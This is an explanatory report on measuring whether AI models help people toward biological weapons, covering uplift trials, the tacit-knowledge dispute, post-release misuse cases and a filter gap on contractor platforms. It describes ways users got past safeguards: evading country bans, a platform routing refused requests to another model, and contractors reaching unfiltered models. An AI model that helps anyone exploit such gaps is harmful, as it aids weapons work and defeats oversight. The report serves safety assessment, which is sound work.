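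An outside physicist can test a model on the published science of nuclear weapons, but most of the important details, including the harder parts of weapon design, are classified. Someone without a security clearance can't write realistic questions about them and might not recognise a dangerous answer. A model could also combine published facts into something that a government keeps secret, and only a person who knew the secret would notice.

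Developers need government specialists to set the questions and judge the answers, and the public may learn only the conclusion. In an early-2026 system card, Anthropic covers nuclear and radiological risks within a single page and biological tests in about ten. The biological section also lists red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

Readers of a nuclear assurance can still ask whether the officials were independent of the developer, which version of the model they tested and how long they had, but they can't check the reasoning. Physicists outside the weapons programme likewise couldn't check the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, which remained secret for 33 years.

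## Trials comparing people with and without an AI model

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether a model that scores well on tests also helps people in practice. They ask some people to attempt a task with the model and others without it, then compare how well the two groups do.

### How an uplift trial works

If people chose whether to use a model, the more able or determined might choose it more often, and researchers would mistake their advantage for uplift. Random assignment prevents this, although the groups may still differ by chance. The likely difference shrinks as more people take part, and statisticians can calculate how large it might be.

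The comparison group needs internet access because a real attacker would have it. Researchers also have to keep that group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless proxy, a task that needs similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the materials must stay harmless even if a beginner combines them wrongly. The proxy should also be no harder than the real task, as in tests of a model alone.

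Researchers choose the main outcome before the trial so that they can't pick whichever one looks significant afterwards. If they measured 20 independent outcomes, AI affected none of them, and each had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

The trial must also be large enough. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. When power is low, "no significant difference" may mean only that too few people took part.

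### The planning studies of 2024

Early studies tested planning rather than laboratory work. In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, for which small teams wrote attack plans. Teams with a model did not write significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. The models were public versions, which sometimes refused to help.

In the same month, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The study used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI did not consider the results statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations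 old, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

### The eight-week laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial so far is the Active Site study whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

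An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that the tasks did not add up to a hazardous procedure. They told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants worked alone and could make as many attempts as they liked.

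Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The people judging the samples did not know which group each came from. After the sessions ended, the team lowered the pass mark for one task fivefold because the materials it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. The team did this before learning which participants had used AI, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

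| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

These percentages count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. None of the differences is statistically significant.

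Growing cells was the task that came closest to showing a benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of five independent tasks, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The benefit for growing cells is plausible, especially as the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, but it needs confirmation.

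### Effects the trial could not exclude

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence and five in the internet group did. The ratio of the success rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

The success rate was about a fifth lower in the AI group, but two more successes there would have raised it to 1.18 times the other group's rate. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for this ratio, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In absolute terms, the interval runs from about ten fewer completions per 100 people to seven more.

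The trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, and about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual rates were so low that the comparison depended on the nine people who completed it.

To see what the trial could have missed, suppose AI doubled the odds of success. In the internet group, 5 people succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds were 5/71, or 0.070. Doubling them gives 0.141, which is equivalent to a success rate of

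0.141 ÷ 1.141 ≈ 12.3%

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of this size, a near-doubling of the success rate. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to 17.4%, the trial would still have missed the effect 27% of the time.

The trial is better evidence against very large effects. If a quarter of novices with AI could complete the sequence, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about 1 in 200,000. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate is roughly 2% to 13%. A developer could therefore use the trial to argue that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks, but not that the models gave novices no help.

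Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. The earlier interval, for completing all three core tasks, has the same upper end by coincidence. The 1.42 is the best single estimate of the benefit, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with AI.

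The statistical model gave a benefit of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than the roughly 2.9 obtained by compounding a benefit of 1.42 across three tasks (1.42³), because the statistical model allowed for the same person having to succeed at every task and for AI helping more with some tasks than others.

The AI group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers' summary of the trial, calls the results a positive trend. The 21 results are not independent, because nobody can reach a later step of a task without passing the earlier ones. Partial progress still matters to a biosecurity assessment, because someone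 who nearly succeeds in eight weeks might succeed in twelve.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when they did the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

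The 4.16 figure appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy. Without AI, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues report just over 17%, so novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices often had much longer, so the comparison exaggerates the novices' ability relative to the experts'.

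The study was less rigorously designed than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background did most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding problems, and most attempted only one. Most of the people doing the written tasks received hourly pay with no reward for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist without AI. These weaknesses could inflate the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

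The exception was a long virology problem on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. All the participants had received the scientific paper behind the problem. If finding that paper is usually the hard part, a model helps less when participants already have it.

AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself and novices with AI scored 25%. So people sometimes ignored or spoiled good answers, and they might gain more as they learn to use the models. A trial of novices in their first months with a model may therefore understate its eventual effect on written tasks like these.

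Zhang and colleagues also noted that 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which they regard as a failure of the safeguards. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard need not block every question on it.

### A small trial at Los Alamos

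Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five people had only the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by four to three or better half the time by chance. The results are compatible with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but provide almost no evidence for it.

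To learn as much as possible about each stage, the staff also helped participants who got stuck. This makes the trial less useful for measuring how a novice would do alone, but the trial revealed some ways AI can mislead people. In preliminary tests, a version of ChatGPT with access to a camera often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should aim for detailed description rather than statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests. Description is better for learning how a model helps or misleads its users. But a developer who claims that uplift is small needs an upper bound on it, and a trial of ten people cannot provide a useful one, even if researchers observe the participants closely.

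They also advise choosing a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, since AI cannot add much to a high success rate. A trial with such a difficult task can still have enough statistical power. For example, if nobody in Hong and colleagues' internet group had completed the core sequence, five successes among the 77 people with AI would have been statistically significant.

### Wrong advice in the AI group

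In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and RAND reported on why the models had not helped novices more in the eight-week trial (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The team compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks, mainly for the DNA-assembly task. In that task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work, and those who chose wrongly could not succeed, however skilled they were.

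Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for this task and only 12 completed it. Rodriguez and colleagues judged each person by their last attempt and found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, which made it look as if most had a good plan but lacked the practical skill to carry it out. Many of them had requested the right materials along with others, and then used the wrong ones.

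| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials or method | 31 |
| Used a workable approach and failed | 17 |
| Used a workable approach and succeeded | 12 |

Almost half of the 65 failures involved a plan that could not have worked, and about a quarter involved a workable one. Of the 29 people who chose a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole group.

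If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found a workable approach may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the practical stage anyway.

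The models often gave wrong advice, but participants also made their own choices, so not every unworkable plan was a model's fault. These figures also cannot show how much better the AI group would have done than the internet group with better advice. Estimating that would require scoring the internet group in the same way, because some of its members probably also started with a bad plan. The reanalysis does show that better advice could have removed one obstacle to success.

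Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written questions. They expect a new trial might find more uplift. This seems likely for DNA assembly, where the advice was poor and the planning took place on a computer.

### Trials with trained biologists

AI could help experts most, because they already know how to work in a laboratory, so a trial of novices may miss the largest effect. Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates, but only on written work. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, their scores on a virology planning task were 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which scores averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, out of 1. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

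A ratio can make the effect on experts look smaller than it is. The experts' rise from 0.37 to 0.64 is a 1.7-fold increase, about half the relative gain in Zhang and colleagues' novice study. But the absolute gain is 27 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the novices. The tasks and scoring differed, so this does not prove that experts gain more, but it is a reason to report both measures.

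These trials are better evidence about planning than a model's test score is, because the biologists decided what to ask and which answers to use. They are weaker evidence about whether the work would succeed, because a plan with one serious mistake can get a fairly high mark and still fail, though an experienced biologist might find and correct the mistake in the laboratory.

A company's trials can affect its decisions before there is any laboratory evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that a trial in which novices did notably better with AI help contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier studies of this kind for using as few as eight to ten people. At that size, one unusually able participant can change the result considerably.

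### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many inability arguments about novices depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn only by practice. They hold only if an untrained person cannot do the work, however good the model's advice. If so, a developer can concede that its model beats virologists on written tests and still argue that it gives novices little help with a weapon.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still lists a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts. Romero-Severson and colleagues think skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for untrained people. In the eight-week trial, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence despite having a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn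 some laboratory skills better from demonstrations than from text.

Scientists at SecureBio argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than it appears. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers both skills that beginners pick up quickly and judgement that takes years to acquire. The group, which has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, estimates how long different skills take to learn.

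| Skill | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They point out that American institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biology. These figures are good evidence that many people can learn the skills, but weaker evidence of what someone working alone could do, because most students have teachers, equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes.

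The results for growing cells support Jia and colleagues' view more directly. Experts had expected this task to be difficult because it relies on skills usually taught in person, yet 55% of the internet group learned it without a teacher or an AI model. The low success rates for the other two core tasks only partly support the opposite view, because the reanalysis traced many failures in DNA assembly to a bad plan.

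Much of the disagreement is about which skills an attacker would need. A few months of practice might be enough for a novice if the easiest way to cause harm requires only documented techniques, but if it requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, the novice would probably need years of practice or a model that could diagnose them. Specialists cannot settle this in public without describing the method, so outsiders have to rely partly on the specialists' judgement.

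The trial was also short. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks and had agreed not to study the techniques outside the sessions. On Jia and colleagues' estimates, many would still have been learning to carry out whole procedures when the trial ended. Their failure in that time is therefore compatible with either side's position. It supports an assurance about novices with a few weeks, but is much weaker evidence about a determined person with a year.

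The tacit-knowledge barrier provides little assurance about people who already have the skills. A biologist with years of laboratory experience may need only knowledge from a neighbouring field, and the review notes that experts might use AI to bridge such gaps. For these people, an inability argument would have to depend on what the model does not know.

### People and models that nobody has tested

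No published laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models. The newest model in Hong and colleagues' trial came out in August 2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results were published in February 2026. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider it impractical to run such a trial for every release. They suggest using a few large trials to find out where people need help, then building cheaper tests of those points. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of old and new models' advice takes a similar approach.

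Repeating the trial would still be valuable, because correcting one kind of mistake may only reveal another obstacle. With the same number of people, researchers would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, the result that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine. Detecting a smaller benefit would take more people, a longer trial or an easier set of tasks.

No published trial has measured AI uplift among experts in a laboratory. Such a trial would be expensive. Because experts differ widely in their experience, researchers would need either many participants or a group with similar training. They would also have to choose a task outside the participants' speciality, because people who already know how to do something cannot show much uplift.

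Teams are another gap. RAND's planning study used teams, but in both laboratory trials people worked alone, whereas real attackers could divide the work. The success rates for the separate tasks give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Suppose five people drawn at random from the AI group each attempt all three core tasks, and the team needs at least one success at each. If the results are independent, the chance is

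(1 − 0.31⁵) × (1 − 0.84⁵) × (1 − 0.82⁵) ≈ 36%

For five people from the internet group, the figure is about 29%. Both figures are far higher than the 5% to 7% for individuals, and the difference between one person and five is much larger than the difference between the groups. The calculation leaves out the work of combining the tasks, which nobody in the trial had to do. A team may also quarrel or attract attention. Still, the calculation shows that an assurance about a lone novice may not cover five novices working together.

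Even a trial of experts in teams would cover only part of an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, turn the biological agent into a weapon and release it. A model might help at any of these stages, or influence whether someone decides to try. Researchers cannot safely test the whole sequence, so Guerra's team relies on what she calls "snapshots" of separate parts.

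## Evidence from AI models in use

Monitoring a model after release gives more direct evidence than an uplift trial of who seeks dangerous help and whether the safeguards stop them. In a trial, volunteers attempt a task that researchers chose, often with the model's safety filters switched off. After release, the developer can observe people pursuing their own aims, with their own money and laboratories, while its usual safeguards are running.

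Evidence from models in use has no comparison group. A developer can see that a virologist used its model for a month, but not how far the virologist would have got without it. The developer also sees only the activity on its own service that its monitoring covers.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence from its own platform. In each case, the users got around the company's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

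| Research | What the filters did | Possible benefit | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity | Blocked the requests | Vaccines and treatments | The work was to take place at a military institute |
| Plans for experiments on bird influenza adapted to mammals | Kept the work on older, weaker models | Earlier warning of natural pandemic strains | The work could create such a strain |
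| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox disable immune defences | Allowed it | Weakened viruses | The same knowledge could help preserve or enhance a virus |
| Catalogue of venom toxins and a tool for designing new ones | Largely allowed it | Painkillers and other drugs | The tool could also design paralysing agents |
| Redesign of several toxins on a computer | Largely allowed it | Drugs | The researcher wanted progress reports to stay vague about the agents |

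The first applicant worked through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent requests to another company's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped to edit write-ups of the same research, and Anthropic inferred from this that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. A blocked request is therefore weak evidence that a filter stopped the research, though it is good evidence that the filter works.

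Anthropic judged that its models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design in the influenza case. In the case involving relatives of smallpox, the newer Opus 5 drafted a complete application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. This appears to be much greater uplift, but the model may have saved the laboratory's staff time without giving them a new ability, since a laboratory with high-containment facilities probably employs people who can write such an application.

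Anthropic could not establish what the researchers intended. It describes them as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. Questioning them might not have settled the matter, because most of the thousands of researchers who worked on biological weapons in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme thought their work was basic or defensive science.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had potentially harmful uses. Anthropic concludes that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access rules to do such work, but it does not conclude that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The evidence supports this conclusion but little more. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse,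 and a search of state institutions would probably miss a lone attacker.

### Misuse that a developer cannot see

Other companies have said less about what they find. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI trains its models to handle biological requests safely, monitors continuously for abuse and works with biosecurity experts. These precautions don't show whether OpenAI has found cases like Anthropic's. A company that publishes no cases may have had none, missed them or kept them private.

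Outsiders sometimes find clearer evidence of intent. According to the same article, University of Cambridge researchers reported in July 2026 that militants from Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had used tools from five AI companies, partly to design explosive devices. This is strong evidence that violent groups use AI models, but it does not show how much the models helped them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor it. One user in Anthropic's report was building software for attacking air defences and ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic knew about the private model because the user had connected it to the same software. If the user had worked only with the private model, Anthropic would not have seen any of the work.

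A developer can also miss an attempt that is still under way. Someone may ask a few harmless-looking questions this year and begin laboratory work next year, when the developer may no longer have the conversation.

### No known attack so far

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI model enabled a mass-casualty attack. But few people seem to attempt such attacks, so this is less reassuring than it would be if many had tried and failed. In the Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished, several people working on biological risks pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995. Their use of a 31-year-old example suggests that such groups are rare.

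The record is weaker still because attempts take time to prepare. Suppose five groups a year have begun a serious attempt in the three years that capable models have been available. If attempts took no time, there would be 15 failures, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of success would be 18% per attempt. If each attempt takes two years, only the five groups that started in the first year have finished, and the bound rises to 45%. For a model released six months ago, no attempt has finished, so the record provides no bound.

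The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a long delay between models making an attack possible and the first attack, because few people want to cause mass death, and those few face many obstacles and mostly never act. If this is right, the record could contain no attacks for years after the danger had become real.

Anthropic has estimated the risk from novel weapons by multiplying the chances of three steps. As thezvi reports the figures, each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful group has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon or releasing it by accident. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the steps give for ten such groups:

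10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.005%

10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 2%

The highest estimate, 2% per decade, is 400 times the lowest, but three years without an attack are too few to show which is closer to the truth. The chance of three such years is 99.4% at the highest estimate, which is about 0.2% a year, and almost 100% at the lowest. By the 3/N rule, it would take 1,500 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no more than 0.2% a year.

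thezvi thinks several of these inputs are too low, especially the chance that a group uses a weapon it has managed to make. He also distrusts arguments that reach a small number by multiplying several unlikely steps. The record of attacks cannot settle this dispute, but evidence about the first step might. Reports of people seeking help, including those whom filters blocked, accumulate much faster than attacks do.

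### From inability to safeguards

According to Anthropic, tests clearly showed that its 2025 models fell well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer rule out such help from its current models. Filters on the older models were meant mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Filters on recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, restrict a much wider range of biological questions. The Irish Times reports that Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

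Anthropic changed its argument in stages. For known weapons, its *Risk Report* (February 2026) already relied on safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. For novel weapons, Anthropic still argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help well-resourced groups, or to give novices enough help to develop such weapons.

If the tests were good enough, an inability argument holds for every user, even a thief who copies the model. A safeguard argument depends on what the company does every day after release. It holds only if the filters run on all traffic, vetting keeps dangerous people away from unfiltered models, and nobody steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

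Small gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 98% of traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 3% get through, two-thirds of them because the filter never ran. An attacker who discovers the gap can send every request through it, and the filter will stop none of them.

A filter that runs everywhere can still allow dangerous work. Anthropic deliberately let most of the toxin research through, because its filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic scale. It concluded that no filter can reliably infer a user's intent in such highly technical work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run vetted-access programmes.

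Vetting has to resolve the question that Anthropic could not answer in its five cases. For users exempt from its filters, Anthropic says it manually checks whether the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and protects its information. These checks should exclude impostors, but they are less suited to detecting a real institute's hidden purpose. The influenza researcher, for instance, worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the procedures that drug companies already use for dangerous materials. That would help more with vetting drug companies than with detecting a state programme that conceals what it is studying.

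Even if a model's weights stay secure, rivals can reproduce some of its abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way, and Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological tasks even if the collected answers contain little biology.

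### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed in its next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, that the first condition had not held. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026.

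About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews could not detect the problem.

The vetting condition had failed on the same platforms. Outside suppliers screened the contractors, and many of these suppliers could not have stopped even people seeking known chemical or biological weapons, the group covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. According to a footnote in the report, a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

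To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own staff typed on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk.

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not part of the reported check |
| Deliberate red-teaming by contractors | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
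| Other contractor work | 62 | All |

The reviewers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have helped with either good or harm. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi doubts that their shortness is reassuring, since an attacker missing one piece of knowledge might need only one answer.

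The search covered all the affected traffic, so it is much better evidence than a small sample would be. Its weakest part is the red-teaming group. By the 3/N rule, finding no misuse in 30 conversations gives an upper bound of about 10%, or nearly 40 of the 378. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so a malicious one would be hard to distinguish from the rest, and Anthropic had identified this role in a footnote as a way in. The search also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous questions that someone might have worded innocently.

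The result also does not show that such gaps are harmless in general. If few contractors knew the filters were off, few had a reason to exploit the gap. If attackers knew about a gap, the result could be very different.

Anthropic's February report, published while the filters were still off, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now says it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it revised the February rating to "low" because it had learned that a condition the original rating depended on was false, though it had found no attack and no clear misuse. thezvi points out that these labels have no strict definition, so outsiders cannot tell how far the estimated probability moved.

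The same report raised its rating of the risk that a model itself acts harmfully in a high-stakes setting, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) links that change to recent cybersecurity incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the revised biological risk rating to the filter gap.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It learned of another on the contractor platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and its review found that nobody had taken model weights.

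Anthropic's monitoring had also missed failures in cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic says it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

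No outside body has checked the August report's account of the contractor platforms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but has not. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

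## The chance that the assessment itself is wrong

Anthropic rated a risk "very low" without knowing that its filters were off on the contractor platforms. This was an argument error, a mistake in the theory, model, data or calculation behind a risk estimate. Such errors matter most when the estimated risk is tiny, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to calculate their effect.

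### The formula

Suppose experts calculate that a technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure applies only if their argument is sound. Since the argument must be either sound or flawed, the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and the full probability is the sum of the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and sound) + P(catastrophe and flawed)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. This gives the formula, in which the bar means "given that":

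P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

The experts have supplied only the first of these four quantities. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe if it is. Among 100 billion technologies with equally convincing safety arguments, the 99 billion with sound arguments would produce 99 catastrophes, and the billion with flawed ones would produce 1,000. The total is 1,099 catastrophes, or about one per 90 million technologies, which is eleven times the stated risk.

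| Stated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk | Part due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1% |
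| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 92 | 9% |

The second row shows that refining the calculation until the stated risk is a thousand times smaller hardly changes the overall risk. Experts would do more good by looking for flaws. The fourth row is the example Ord and colleagues use. In the last row, the stated risk is large enough that the possible flaw makes little difference, which is why engineers can usually ignore this problem for ordinary accidents.

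The same reasoning applies when experts call a catastrophe impossible. The first term of the formula is then zero, but the second is not.

When experts put a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in their assessment could mean that the true figure is much higher, but there is very little room for it to be lower. Ord and colleagues agree that for estimates in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the experts had overstated the risk.

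### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculations turn the model into a number. Theories and models need only be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory of gravity can be adequate even though physicists have a better one.

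Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a theory error. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat. This is less than a hundredth of the true age. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, and more careful work within the physics of his day would not have revealed the omission.

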